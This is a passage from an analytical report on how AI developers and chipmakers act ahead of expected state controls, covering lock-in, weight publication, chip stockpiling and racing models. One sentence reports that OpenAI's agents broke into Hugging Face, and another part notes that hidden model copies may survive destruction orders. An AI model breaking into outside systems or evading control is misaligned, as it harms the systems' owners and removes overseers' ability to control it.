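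The example suggests that short leads help to keep customers from switching suppliers. A business that expects its supplier to catch up soon has little reason to pay to switch, but a lasting price difference can make switching worthwhile. Such differences exist; Yeni Şafak reports that the Chinese company Moonshot sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

Network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it, can add to the cost of switching. Suppose 30 repair firms and software suppliers have connected their systems to A's product because most insurers use it, and each new connection to B would cost the insurer $10,000. That adds $300,000, bringing the cost of moving to $900,000. Every further insurer that chooses A also gives suppliers another reason to connect to A first. The effect is weaker than it is for a telephone network, because A's model reads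 a claim equally well however many insurers use it, and suppliers can connect to both developers.

A customer can also remove most of the barrier to switching in advance. If the insurer writes its software so that any task can go to either model, switching might cost $50,000, which is worth paying even for a seven-week lead. Such a customer gives A almost no protection from competitors or officials.

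Evidence on how readily businesses switch AI suppliers is mixed. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled 13% of text traffic in April 2026 and more than half in August. But Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money that Vercel's customers spent on models, Yeni Şafak reports, so many of them seem to have combined suppliers and kept paying for Claude where quality mattered. Software developers also probably switch more readily than a hospital or a bank would.

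Among American businesses, Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of customers for the first time in April 2026, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). This shows that a rival could overtake an established supplier within a few years. It doesn't show how many customers OpenAI lost, because a company can buy from both.

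Anthropic's existing customers have mostly bought more. Its net revenue retention is about 900%, according to Sacra, which means that a group of customers now spends about nine times what the same group spent a year earlier. Growth on that scale could hide many departures, since one customer that multiplies its spending makes up for several that leave.

The third quarter of 2026 is better evidence of what happens when a developer falls behind. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes it as a rough patch for the quality of Anthropic's models compared with OpenAI's. Anthropic's revenue still rose from $11.6 billion to about $17 billion, although growth was much slower than in the previous quarter. Customers evidently didn't leave in large numbers as soon as a competitor had the better product. But because Anthropic was short of capacity, new buyers may have replaced some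 who left.

A developer therefore seems to keep its customers longer than a capability lead, though customers are not bound as firmly as the developer is by its supply contracts. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* quotes analyst Harrison Rolfes as saying that Anthropic needs to win business customers quickly and become so embedded in their work that leaving is almost impossible. This strategy makes business sense even without a trigger law.

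### Weights that nobody can recall

Publishing a model's weights is quick and permanent. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training a leading model can take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a few in a single cluster can run it (Barnett, 2026, *The Closing Window*). Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, officials have no practical way to find every copy.

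The published model doesn't improve, so it falls behind newer ones at the usual speed, but its capabilities remain available, including any dangerous ones. A government can punish companies that sell access to the model, which would keep it out of most lawful businesses but wouldn't remove the private copies.

Publishing a model protects the technology much better than it protects the developer's income, because anyone can then run the model without paying. A developer that lives by selling access would give up a large part of what it wanted to protect. Publishing makes more sense for a company that earns its money elsewhere or expects to lose its model anyway. For example, a developer that feared a destruction order under the superintelligence ban might publish just before the law passed. Copies of the model would survive the order, but its former owners would gain little from that.

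Even an unpublished model may be hard to destroy for certain. During training, developers keep many copies spread over many chips, along with saved versions from earlier stages. Barnett writes that nobody yet knows how to prove that every copy is gone. But a hidden copy can't openly earn money, so it matters more to a government worried about danger than to shareholders.

### Growing until a ban would hurt

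A company can also protect itself by entering a market before the law is settled and growing quickly, so that by the time officials consider a restriction, enough people depend on the product to make the restriction unpopular. Legal scholars call this regulatory entrepreneurship when changing the law is a central part of the company's business plan. In the single-firm model, this strategy lowers q′, the chance that the law binds a firm that has hurried.

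ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* reports a 2026 survey of 500 American executives by Zapier, which sells automation software. In the survey, 47% said their company would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off its service the next day. The executives may have overestimated the disruption, since few of them had tried to manage without the service.

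With the export-control directive of June 2026, officials acted against Anthropic even though it had thousands of large business customers. Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the software company Avantra, told ITPro that the order barred only foreign nationals from the models, but that Anthropic could meet the deadline only by cutting off every user. He said companies that had prepared to lose a supplier were hardly affected, while the others had to scramble. The order applied to only two models, which left customers with others to fall back on, so the episode shows little about how officials would weigh a shutdown of everything Anthropic sells.

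Customers who depend on AI in general protect the industry from a broad ban better than they protect any one developer from a narrow order. If officials shut down one developer, its customers can switch to another, and the easier the switch, the less they will complain. About 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through its cloud partners, ITPro reports, and the largest of these, Google and Amazon, also develop rival models that they could offer instead. A shutdown of every large developer would leave customers without an alternative, including businesses that had spread their work over several suppliers.

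Shareholders are another possible source of support. Anthropic planned to offer some of its shares to small investors through brokers such as Charles Schwab and Robinhood, according to Infobae. Each of these investors would have something to lose if the state took half the company. Their support would matter most against the ownership bill, because customers might not notice a change of shareholders and would have little reason to object.

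Growth can also bring state control closer. The Kill Switch Act and the ownership bill both apply only above a certain revenue, so a company can become subject to them as its revenue grows. The state also has more profit to take from larger companies. Data centres are a developer's most visible assets, and they have already drawn official attention. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users.

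Large sites are also easier to control. Barnett notes that a relatively small number of big data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power, which makes the chips much easier to track than if they were scattered. A developer that builds a large site to secure its future therefore also makes its chips easier to inspect.

### The closing-window argument

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has co-written proposals for halting dangerous AI development, argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI if they wait. He says a serious restriction would require a limit on the computing used for training, chips gathered in data centres that inspectors can monitor, limits on some research, and enough checking across borders for rival states to trust each other. He then asks what could make such a system unworkable.

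He lists 15 developments and judges how easily governments could reverse each one. Five are almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model and continued progress in training methods. Six are difficult, such as the spread of chips to places where nobody can track them, and society's growing dependence on AI. The other four, including the political influence of AI companies, are reversible. These ratings suggest that a developer gains more lasting protection from customers who need its product than from lobbyists.

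A trigger can weaken over time as training methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls each year to between a third and a sixtieth of its former amount. Even at the slower rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take about a ninth as many in two years. A developer could then build an equally capable model well below the threshold in the superintelligence ban, unless officials had lowered it. A long announcement period therefore helps developers even if they carry on as planned.

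Barnett admits that nobody can say where the points of no return lie, and concludes that governments should act early. Others could draw a different conclusion from the same uncertainty, because an early restriction also has drawbacks and might prove unnecessary. Barnett's argument is also about governments' means of control, but their willingness to use those means can grow even as the means shrink. For example, the Hugging Face break-in made a shutdown law more likely within weeks, even though the technology was still spreading.

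One of his suggestions could encourage the rush he wants to avoid. He would ideally let existing AI systems keep running unless they are catastrophically dangerous, so that the public loses less from restraint. This grandfathering would make a restriction easier to pass, but it would also give a developer that expected it a reason to release its next model before the restriction began.

How long a government has to impose control depends on the kind of control. Barnett's system needs international checking because a dangerous model built anywhere could threaten everyone, and he says his analysis applies less to governments willing to accept weaker assurance. A tax paid in shares needs a company with known shareholders and a legal home within the government's reach, but no search for hidden chips. Anthropic will still have both after its rivals have overtaken its current models. If the trigger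 imposes such a tax, delay helps the developer mainly by giving its owners time to take money out or build political support.

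## How AI and chip firms have acted before announced rules

Some AI developers have already had to act before an expected government cut-off, although it came from a foreign government and applied to their supplies. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It has tightened the restrictions several times since, and Chinese companies often had some idea of what was coming. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which train their own large models, bought chips before new restrictions took effect.

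The U.S. government could cut these companies off from chips, but it couldn't take their shares or shut down their services. Their purchases are therefore good evidence about whether AI developers hurry to secure something they need, but weaker evidence about whether a developer would hurry to release a model or sign up customers.

The evidence also varies in quality. Customs records and company accounts measure what buyers received. Figures for orders mostly come from journalists' unnamed sources, and buyers who fear a shortage may ask for more than they expect to get. For model releases, the only evidence is often that a release and a rule came close together, so any link between them is conjecture.

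### A year's supply of chips

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, launched the H20 in the first half of 2024, a chip weakened to comply with the American limits. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent began preparing that year in case Washington restricted it too, according to KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*, first published by Nikkei Asia. They asked Nvidia for about a million H20s, roughly a year's supply, ideally delivered by the end of May 2025. One source put these rush orders at more than $12 billion. The Standard cites a report that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025.

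On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales that quarter before the licence rule, and said it was unable to ship another $2.5 billion. That quarter, buyers therefore received well under half of what they had reportedly ordered.

Nvidia also expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the following quarter. By these figures, it would have sold about $15 billion of H20s in six months without the rule, which makes the reported orders believable. But Nvidia had some reason to make the loss look large, because it had warned that the restriction would help its competitors.

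Chinese companies also wanted more chips for ordinary reasons. Early in 2025 the low-cost models of the Chinese start-up DeepSeek became very popular, and in February Tencent began adding them to its WeChat app, which then needed far more computing power. Higher demand could explain large orders, but it doesn't easily explain why the companies wanted a year's supply within a few months, or why they began preparing in 2024. An executive at a leading Chinese technology company told Nikkei Asia that "every major Chinese tech company had been stockpiling H20 in advance". Fear of the rule probably brought forward a good part of the buying, though the sales figures don't distinguish its effect from DeepSeek's.

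Buying early was an easy decision under the single-firm model. A chip that reached China before the rule stayed usable afterwards, like a truck with an old-style engine, so s was close to 1. The companies needed chips anyway, so C was small. Eugene Lee, an AI engineer in Hong Kong, told Nikkei Asia that many large Chinese models still depended on more powerful Nvidia chips bought before earlier restrictions.

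Nvidia bore much of the cost, taking a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock it could no longer sell and supplies it had promised to buy. A supplier that expands to meet a rush of orders can lose a lot of money if the rule arrives sooner than expected.

### Short notice and long expectation

American officials had worried about this kind of buying from the start. The first controls, in October 2022, came with little notice, and some companies asked for longer delays before future rules took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chipmaking machines and stockpile parts for supercomputers. The bureau was defending its own decision, but it had also seen how the market behaved over the following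 year.

For its next round, the bureau chose a delay of about 30 days, which still gave Nvidia time to try to deliver orders early. In August 2023 Data Center Dynamics relayed a report that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips amid fears of new restrictions. Only $1 billion of that was for delivery in 2023. On 17 October the bureau announced tighter limits, to start on 17 November. Nvidia had already filled its Chinese orders for 2023 and was pushing to deliver some of the 2024 orders before the start date, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2023). On 23 October, six days after the announcement, the government told Nvidia that the limits applied to its main data-centre chips immediately, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023).

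Notice periods for new rules have stayed short. The latest rule came out on 16 November 2026 and, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026), took effect three days later. *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (Tang, 2026) reports that the rule is meant to stop China from using American technology through overseas data centres.

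Short notice does little to prevent stockpiling if buyers already expect the rule. In 2024 Huawei, Baidu and several start-ups stockpiled high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, according to three sources in a Reuters report carried by the Taipei Times (2024). They had increased their purchases from Samsung early in the year, and by August the press expected the US to announce export controls on this memory within weeks. The controls did not arrive until 2 December. Chinese firms could still buy the memory in massive volumes until then because the earlier rules mainly restricted processors, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*.

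One of the Reuters sources said China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of 2024. We can't tell whether that reflects a rush without knowing the share in a normal year. Huawei was also making its own AI chips, which needed the memory regardless of what the US government was planning.

A bill in Congress gives companies much more warning than these rules did, because Congress introduces and debates bills in public, while an agency can write a rule in private and publish it suddenly.

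### Machines that take months to arrive

Customs records give firmer numbers for chipmaking machines. The most important of these machines are lithography systems, which form circuit patterns on silicon, and the Dutch company ASML makes most of the world's advanced ones. In January 2023, Japan and the Netherlands agreed to restrict exports of chipmaking machines, as the United States had requested. Japan's controls began in July. The Dutch government began requiring export licences for certain machines in September, and further controls were due in January 2024.

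China imported $8.7 billion of chipmaking equipment in the third quarter of 2023, 93% more than a year earlier, and its imports of Dutch lithography equipment grew more than sixfold, according to China Economic Review. Its imports from the Netherlands rose 29.5% in October, and an analyst quoted in South China Morning Post's *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit* saw an effort to buy from ASML "before the drawbridge gets pulled up". In November it imported 16 Dutch lithography systems for $762.7 million, a rise of 1,050% from a year earlier, according to South China Morning Post's *China's imports of Dutch chip-making equipment surged tenfold in November*.

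The last percentage exaggerates the change, because it implies that imports in November 2022 were worth only about $66 million, enough for one or two machines at the November 2023 average price of about $48 million. That average was up from about $32 million a month earlier, so buyers were probably taking more advanced machines, which were most at risk from the new controls.

Delivery times make it harder to say which rule the buyers were reacting to. According to TechNode (2023), a machine arrives six months to a year after a factory orders it, so Chinese factories probably ordered the machines delivered in the third quarter between July 2022 and March 2023. The first American controls and the January agreement with Japan and the Netherlands both came in those months, but the American announcement of October 2023 came much too late to prompt the orders. At most, it gave buyers a reason to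 press for earlier delivery of machines they had already ordered.

Japanese exports provide weaker evidence. China's imports of Japanese equipment rose by 41.6% between May and June 2023, just before Japan's controls began, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2023). But June's imports were still 10.5% lower than a year earlier, and a few large deliveries could easily explain the one-month rise.

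China was also building new chip factories. Its total imports of chipmaking equipment rose to $5 billion in June and July 2023, from $2.9 billion a year earlier. According to Tom's Hardware's *China Imports $5 Billion Worth of Chipmaking Tools*, the purchases were mainly for kinds of production that the restrictions didn't cover. Companies may have feared that later rules would cover those too, or they may have wanted the factories anyway.

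If buyers had only moved their purchases forward, imports should have slumped after January 2024, as truck sales did after the 2007 engine standard. China's imports of Dutch lithography systems in January and February fell 44.8% from the previous quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's chipmaking tool purchases skyrocket*. But if that compares two months with three, imports at a steady monthly rate would still show a fall of a third. Imports were also 256% higher than a year earlier. The surge therefore looks like a mixture of early buying and lasting expansion, and the expansion may have been the larger part.

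CSIS reports that American chip equipment makers greatly expanded their factories abroad so that they could keep selling to China without breaking the letter of the law. China's direct imports of chipmaking tools from the United States fell by more than 34% in 2025, to about $2 billion, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. That year its imports from Singapore rose by more than 17%, to $5.7 billion, and its imports from Malaysia more than doubled, to $3.4 billion. Tariffs may also have affected where the tools were shipped from, and customs records don't show why a company chose a particular factory.

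A bill in Congress would make stockpiled machines less valuable. The MATCH Act, which members of both chambers introduced in April 2026, would press Japan and the Netherlands to stop their companies from servicing equipment already in certain Chinese factories, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. The allies would have 150 days to align their rules. Factory owners could still buy machines in that time, but they would know that the machines might soon be hard to maintain. Chips need much less upkeep, so restricting service would do little against a stockpile of H20s.

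### Chips built to fit the limit

Companies can also respond to a threshold by redesigning the product. The October 2022 rule restricted powerful chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia had told investors that August that about $400 million in quarterly sales was at risk. It then introduced the A800 and the H800, versions of its best chips with transfer speeds below the limit (Fortune, 2023). Nvidia told journalists that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*.

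This is a form of bunching. Nvidia reduced the feature that the law measured but kept most of what customers were paying for, so Chinese developers still got almost everything that officials had wanted to deny them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the bureau's view that such chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the data-transfer test, kept a limit on a chip's total performance and added one on performance density, which is performance divided by the chip's area. CSET suggests that officials worried about companies using many weaker chips in place of a few strong ones. Officials could have prevented this by lowering the limit on total performance, but a low enough limit would also have covered gaming chips and discontinued data-centre chips.

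If a designer cut Nvidia's A100 chip in half, its total performance would halve, falling below the main limit. Its area would also halve, so its performance density would stay at 6.04. The half-sized chip would still need a licence under the new rule, which covered data-centre chips above a modest level of total performance if their density was 5.92 or higher. Rhodium Group, a research firm, points out that this threshold is slightly below the A100's density.

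The bureau also required companies to notify the government before selling a chip in a band just under the limits to China. Rhodium Group observed that any chipmaker aiming for this band would have to consider the risk that officials would move the limits again after seeing how companies got around them.

Nvidia redesigned its chips again and produced the H20. KrASIA puts it at about a tenth of the H100's computing power for training models and a fifth of its capability for running them. Nvidia had reduced performance much less for the A800, but the H20 still sold well, as the orders described above show. The licence rule of April 2025 then covered the H20, a similar chip from Nvidia's rival AMD, and their equivalents. Nellis and Freifeld report in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that Nvidia had been designing chips to come as close as possible to the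 American limits.

Nvidia sold the A800 for about 11 months before the government restricted it, and the H20 for about a year, long enough to earn billions of dollars. It weakened its chips only after each rule came out, which fits the earlier prediction that a firm gives up little while a threshold is only a possibility and more once it applies.

AI developers could treat a limit on training compute the same way. A developer might stay just below 10^25 operations and make up the difference with better data or training methods. It would then give up little that customers value, as Nvidia did when it slowed the A800's data link.

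Weak enforcement gave Chinese companies another opening. From October 2023 the controls also required a licence for many sales to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, CSET explains. But some Chinese AI companies kept buying advanced chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, according to Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* (2026). One source guessed that they bought hundreds of thousands of chips. The bureau said in guidance in May 2026 that these sales needed a licence, and Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, blamed the bureau's failure to enforce some of its controls. Companies may therefore have more time to act between a rule's start and its enforcement than they had between its announcement and its start.

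### Europe's exemption for models already on sale

The European Union's AI Act introduced duties for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, on 2 August 2025. Under Article 111, a model already on the EU market before that date has until 2 August 2027 to comply, while one that reached the market later, or on the date itself, had to comply immediately.

If developers valued the exemption highly, we would expect them to have released more models in July 2025. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, but Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. If either company had badly wanted two more years to comply, it would probably have tried to launch a few days sooner.

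These dates don't rule out a rush, because a developer may have moved a release from September to July and outsiders would see only the July release. The release of Grok 4 doesn't show that there was a rush either, because developers release models throughout the year. A proper test would need the companies' original planned release dates.

The cut-off may not have mattered much. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* notes that the duties for general-purpose models became enforceable only in August 2026. The exemption gave a model two extra years but protected it from penalties only in the second, and by then most customers would have moved to a newer one. For a product with such a short life, s was hardly larger than k.

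Under Article 111, a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, generally stays exempt if it is on the market before the high-risk duties begin. The exemption lasts until someone significantly changes the system's design, although systems for public authorities have a final deadline. Because it could last for years, it is more valuable than the exemption for general-purpose models. It also gives companies a reason to leave old designs alone, much as power companies kept their exempt boilers running. In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties. If the cut-off for the exemption moves with them, companies will have longer to get systems onto the market without meeting the new requirements. Any rush to do so is still conjecture.

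Developers have also responded to European rules by holding models back. GovAI, a research organisation, examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest EU rate, at about 26%. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases across both markets mainly to regulation.

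Data-protection law was the main cause of the delays, and GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any of them. The UK has similar data-protection rules, so the gap between the two markets seems to come from the EU's stricter enforcement and slower guidance on how the rules apply to AI.

These delays were therefore mostly a response to laws already in force. But they show that developers sometimes wait when they don't know what a law requires, as the theory of investment under uncertainty predicts. Delays have become rarer, perhaps because regulators have clarified the rules. In the first five months of 2026, GovAI found no publicly released model that was late or missing in either market. Waiting also conflicted with the incentive in Article 111 to release early, because a model held back from Europe until September 2025 would have missed the exemption.

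### American developers in 2026

In June 2026, the export-control directive suddenly took two of Anthropic's models offline, and Anthropic restored access after several weeks. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers because officials thought its capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's models. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* describes a scramble in which American developers faced threats of export controls, licensing requirements and talks with agencies that sometimes disagreed with one another.

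This kind of control sets no deadline for a developer to act before. Anthropic's models were already available when officials acted, and that didn't protect them. A developer therefore gains more from persuading officials that its next model is safe than from releasing it a month early. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that companies need to be confident in their safety claims, "because otherwise the world is going to get uncomfortable very fast". He also called the process productive, though his company needed to stay on good terms with the officials involved.

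Developers also slowed down for their own reasons. OpenAI paused model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic had called in June for a mechanism that could pause AI development worldwide. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI progress. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

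Signing the statement required little sacrifice from the companies because it didn't commit any of them to slowing down immediately. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the ability to pause later, not an immediate pause. OpenAI's pause is stronger evidence of restraint because the company lost valuable time, but it followed a security failure, so it shows little about how the company responds to bills.

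A developer hurrying to get ahead of a law would normally want it to arrive late, so it seems odd for developers to ask for government help with slowing down. The signatories say "intense competitive pressure" prevents any one company from slowing down alone, which would make a limit on everyone acceptable to them. Self-interest could also explain the request, since a pause that left existing models on sale would favor the leading company, and established companies can afford compliance costs that might keep new ones out. The employees who signed may also want different things from their employers.

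Nolan and Axios both describe competition as the main obstacle to slowing down. Neither reports that a developer sped up its training, releases or contracts because it expected state control. But both were covering the campaign for a slowdown, and a company trying to get ahead of a law would have little reason to tell a journalist.

Anthropic's largest commercial decisions of 2026 have simpler explanations than a rush to entrench itself before state control, though they are consistent with one. It began signing huge computing deals in 2025, long before Sanders described his ownership bill, and it needed the capacity to serve its customers.

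The timing of Anthropic's share listing is weak evidence that the company was responding to the ownership bill. A listing makes it easier for founders and early investors to sell their shares, which would be valuable if the state might later take half of the company. Anthropic made filings for the listing on 2 and 10 November, just before and just after the midterm elections. But Reuters had already seen a draft of the prospectus in September, and the company had an obvious need to raise money because it had hundreds of billions of dollars of commitments. A board paper that gave the bill as a reason for listing early would be much better evidence.

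## Whether a shared trigger makes rivals race harder

A trigger law would usually apply to several large developers at once, and each watches what the others do. If one brings a release forward to beat the law, its rivals may have to follow, even those that had ignored the bill. But a shared law could also ease the competition, because some developers seem to be racing partly out of fear of each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Whether a trigger law would make such a pause easier or harder depends on how it treats the developer that is ahead when the law takes effect.

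### When safety costs speed

Later work on AI races often builds on a model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains and extends it. Each firm has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety takes effort that could have gone into speed, so a firm's score is its capability minus its safety level. The firm with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would destroy the prize for everyone.

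Suppose the leading firm's capability is 0.2 above the next firm's, and each firm thinks a rival's victory would be 80% as bad as a disaster. If the firms know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.8, or 25%. With a lead of 0.4, it would choose 50%. A close race is therefore more dangerous than one with a clear leader, and the danger grows as firms come to see a rival's victory as worse.

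The firms in this model choose only once, and speed matters only because it decides who wins. Two papers from the autumn of 2026 study how fast developers go.

### Three developers in 18 months

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers during a critical period that begins with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power among research on more capable models, safety research and serving customers. When the developers race, they put half of their computing power into capability research and finish the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a rule that sets the same research share for all three and maximises their combined value, they take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. The slower pace reduces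 the risk because safety research continues, so the developers know more about controlling each new level of capability when they reach it.

Racing developers go faster for two reasons. First, they are competing for commercial leadership, which is more likely to go to whoever finishes earlier. With Gan's figures, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. One of the three developers wins at any pace, so they gain nothing in the contest by speeding up together. Second, a developer that speeds up counts only the danger to its own business, even though a catastrophe at any of the three destroys the value of all of them.

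Gan compares these forces by asking how much a month's delay must lower the industry's cumulative hazard, the sum of its monthly risks, before a developer accepts the delay. Under the common rule, the hazard must fall by 0.25 percentage points to offset the cost of receiving profits later. A racing developer requires a fall of 8.3 points. The contest accounts for 7.5 points, the danger to others for 0.5, and the cost of waiting for the remaining 0.25.

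The contest's contribution to the chance of catastrophe is less clear. The table shows the results when Gan removes each force separately. He doesn't state the 37-month figure, but it follows from his formula.

| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize no longer depends on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
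| Each developer counts all the hazard its research adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 percentage points, or 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the developers already count all the hazard, removing the contest closes only the last 27 points or so, or 39% of the gap. The two shares average about 65%. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the hazard gives three times as much weight to every gain from speed, including its chance of the prize.

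The result also depends on how dangerous AI is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest explains 69% of the gap when Gan removes the contest first and 20% when he removes it second, an average of 44%.

These numbers are a scenario's assumptions and their consequences, not measurements. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the three developers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, then calculated how strong the contest must be to make them do so, so it is unsurprising that he found a strong one. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no contest can produce the assumed behaviour, because the developers would race faster than that even without one. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates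 of 5 to 10%. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so they should be lower than his figure, but the gap is still large.

The common rule is also extreme, because spending 0.06% of computing power on capability research is almost a halt, and no government has proposed a halt lasting nearly six years. If the rule can delay the developers by at most a year, they take 30 months and the chance of catastrophe is 47%.

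### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control for each company to set up: internal controls on its models, a team that checks whether those controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary. It doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or set a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Basu (2026) sums up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

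In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race because it sets no limit on speed and each developer gains as much as before from going faster. The accord could still lower the risk if the audits lead to more safety work. Gan tests this by raising every developer's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, but the developers also raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, which cancels part of the benefit.

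That leaves no computing power for customers. The developers in the model can do without customers because their payoff depends only on what they are worth at the end of the period. A real developer with hundreds of billions of dollars of supply contracts needs income every month, so it couldn't move so much computing power into research. Gan therefore probably overstates how far developers would offset the extra safety work by racing faster.

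According to the accord, it may also eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. This tentative announcement of a future rule gives developers little reason to hurry, because the rule would require checks on how a company works, and a company can't avoid those for long by releasing a model early.

### When restraint can last

In Gan's model, each developer chooses one research share and keeps it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. A safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, advances at its own steady pace, slower than the firms' top speed. If the more capable firm moves ahead of the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

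The firms can race at top speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety does. Fudenberg and Koh ask which of these is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can do better by changing its behaviour alone. The answer depends on two cutoffs for the hazard:

- below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not;
- between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria;
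- above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. With g at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Racing adds 0.5 to a firm's speed compared with pacing. If both firms race, each gains 1 from its own extra speed and loses 0.5 to its rival's, and the net gain of 0.5 isn't worth a hazard above 0.5. But a firm that slows down alone gives up the full 1 from its own extra speed. So when the hazard is 0.9, both firms would be better off pacing, yet neither wants to slow down while the other races.

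Many other models have a middle range like this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each of two developers either always takes safety precautions or never does. If skipping precautions carries less than about a 52% chance of disaster, neither developer takes them. Above about 92%, both do. In between, either outcome can last, and which one the developers reach depends on what each expects the other to do. An announced law matters most in this range because it changes those expectations.

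*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a bleaker race, in which the size of the disaster makes no difference. The winner takes everything and a disaster would hurt every player equally, so the harm cancels out when a player compares waiting with deploying. This model seems to differ from Fudenberg and Koh's on whether one developer's restraint makes everyone safer. If a rival will deploy anyway, waiting gives up the prize without reducing the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can reduce the risk by slowing down, because a rival that sees this may slow down too.

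### Progress that rivals can't see

AI developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, so rivals learn about their progress late. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay before each developer can see the other's progress. Suppose two developers are working at half speed, and one secretly starts racing. If the other finds out after six months, the first has gained a lead worth three months of full-speed work. The other can race in response, but the lead remains. In the middle range of hazard, restraint can last only if the delay is short enough, because a longer delay increases the gain from cheating.

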